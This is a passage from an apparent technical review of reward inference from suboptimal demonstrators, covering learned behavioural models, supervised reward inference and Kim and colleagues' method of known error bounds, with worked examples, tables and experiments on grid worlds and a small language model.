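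Schwarzer and colleagues describe two algorithms that Shah and colleagues (2019) developed to learn the model as a neural network. The first starts with a collection of reward functions and the complete policies they led to, and trains the network to predict the policy from the reward function. The network is a value iteration network, whose structure imitates the repeated calculation of state values in ordinary planning. To interpret a new demonstrator, the algorithm keeps the trained network fixed and adjusts a candidate reward function until the predicted policy matches the observed one. This requires the demonstrator's complete policy as input, so the algorithm depends on the infinite-data assumption in practice as well as in theory. The second algorithm doesn't need known rewards, but relies on the demonstrators being close to optimal. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues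 concluded that learning the model this way involves significant practical difficulties.

Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a behavioural model. Their method, supervised reward inference, trains on a set of tasks, each with several recorded trajectories and a sample of states with their true rewards. One part of the network condenses the trajectories into a description of the task, and another part combines this description with a state to predict that state's reward. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions. The trajectories don't have to be attempts to earn reward, so a gesture towards the goal could work as well as a demonstration.

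They prove that as the training data grow, the predicted reward converges to the average of the true reward over all tasks that could have produced the observed trajectories, weighted by their probability. An agent that maximises this average earns the highest expected reward possible given what the trajectories reveal. The proof assumes, among other things, that new tasks and demonstrators come from the same distribution as the training data and that the network can represent the correct average. Unlimited data here means unlimited training tasks, with a fixed number of trajectories from each demonstrator.

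This guarantee doesn't remove ambiguity. If half of the training demonstrators maximised (0, 1) and half minimised (0, −1), their trajectories would be identical, and the average reward would be 0 in both states. The method would correctly find no evidence in the behaviour about which state is better.

Schwarzer and colleagues report that, in experiments on simulated robotic manipulation, the method inferred rewards efficiently from a wide variety of suboptimal demonstrations. The demonstrators were also simulated, so the researchers knew the demonstrators' rewards exactly. For real people, they suggest either assigning participants goals to pursue or having people label the goals behind ordinary behaviour. The first option assumes that participants adopt the assigned goals, and the second relies on the labellers' judgements about what others want.

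### Demonstrators with a known margin of error

Kim and colleagues replace the behavioural model with a single number for each demonstrator. They assume that the observer knows an upper bound ε on how much reward the demonstrator loses compared with an optimal policy, but not why the loss occurs. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which each demonstrator loses no more than its bound. They require all rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which gives the bounds a fixed scale. They measure loss as an average per step, with later steps discounted.

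In the two-state example, suppose rewards depend only on the state. Each state has two actions, so R(A) + R(B) must equal 0.5, and the true rewards (0, 1) become (0, 0.5). A demonstrator who starts in A and follows the policy with probabilities of 0.8 spends 40 per cent of its discounted time in B. An optimal demonstrator would spend 50 per cent there, so the first demonstrator's true loss is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

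| Assumed bound ε | Feasible values of R(B) | Includes the true value, 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.20 to 0.45 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.19 to 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.13 to 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0 to 0.50 | Yes |

A bound excludes the true reward if it is slightly too low and excludes nothing if it is too high. Even the exact bound allows some values of R(B) below 0.25, which would make A somewhat better than B. Kim and colleagues assume in their theorems that the bounds are never low enough to exclude a reward function they want to recover. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a tight bound is a normative assumption, because choosing one presupposes that the demonstrator is doing fairly well.

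A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the feasible set if it visits state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited and its bound, ε, is low enough. The bound is low enough if it is smaller than the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent on those new pairs, divided by the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 10 pairs and the new one spends 20 per cent of its discounted time on other pairs, any bound below 0.02 is enough.

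Kim and colleagues also prove two results about recovering the reward functions under which the unseen optimal policy is optimal. They measure the remaining error as the most this policy could lose under any reward function in the feasible set. The first result limits the error if the demonstrators' bounds are small and some weighted average of their behaviour is close to optimal.

The second result doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator. Suppose the optimal policy loses more than δ under some wrong reward function. If a demonstrator would earn at least ε − δ less than the optimal policy under that function, its total loss exceeds ε, which violates its bound and excludes the function. If the demonstrators together exclude every such reward function this way, the error is at most δ. This requires nearly exact bounds for at least some demonstrators. The observer also cannot check the condition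 directly, because it depends on the optimal policy, which nobody has demonstrated.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could move the agent elsewhere. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The table shows how much the optimal policy lost under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps. The comparison method was a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

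| Method | One demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method hardly improved because it tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often. At any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators made the same mistake, so the method treated it as a preference. Kim and colleagues prove that this method and one based on ranking the demonstrators can remain wrong by a fixed amount, even on data for which their own error bound is as small as desired.

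They found a similar difference when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the trained model preferred the correct solution to a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

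In practice, the observer may not know how suboptimal each demonstrator is. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. But to measure performance, the observer needs evidence beyond the demonstrations of what counts as good behaviour.
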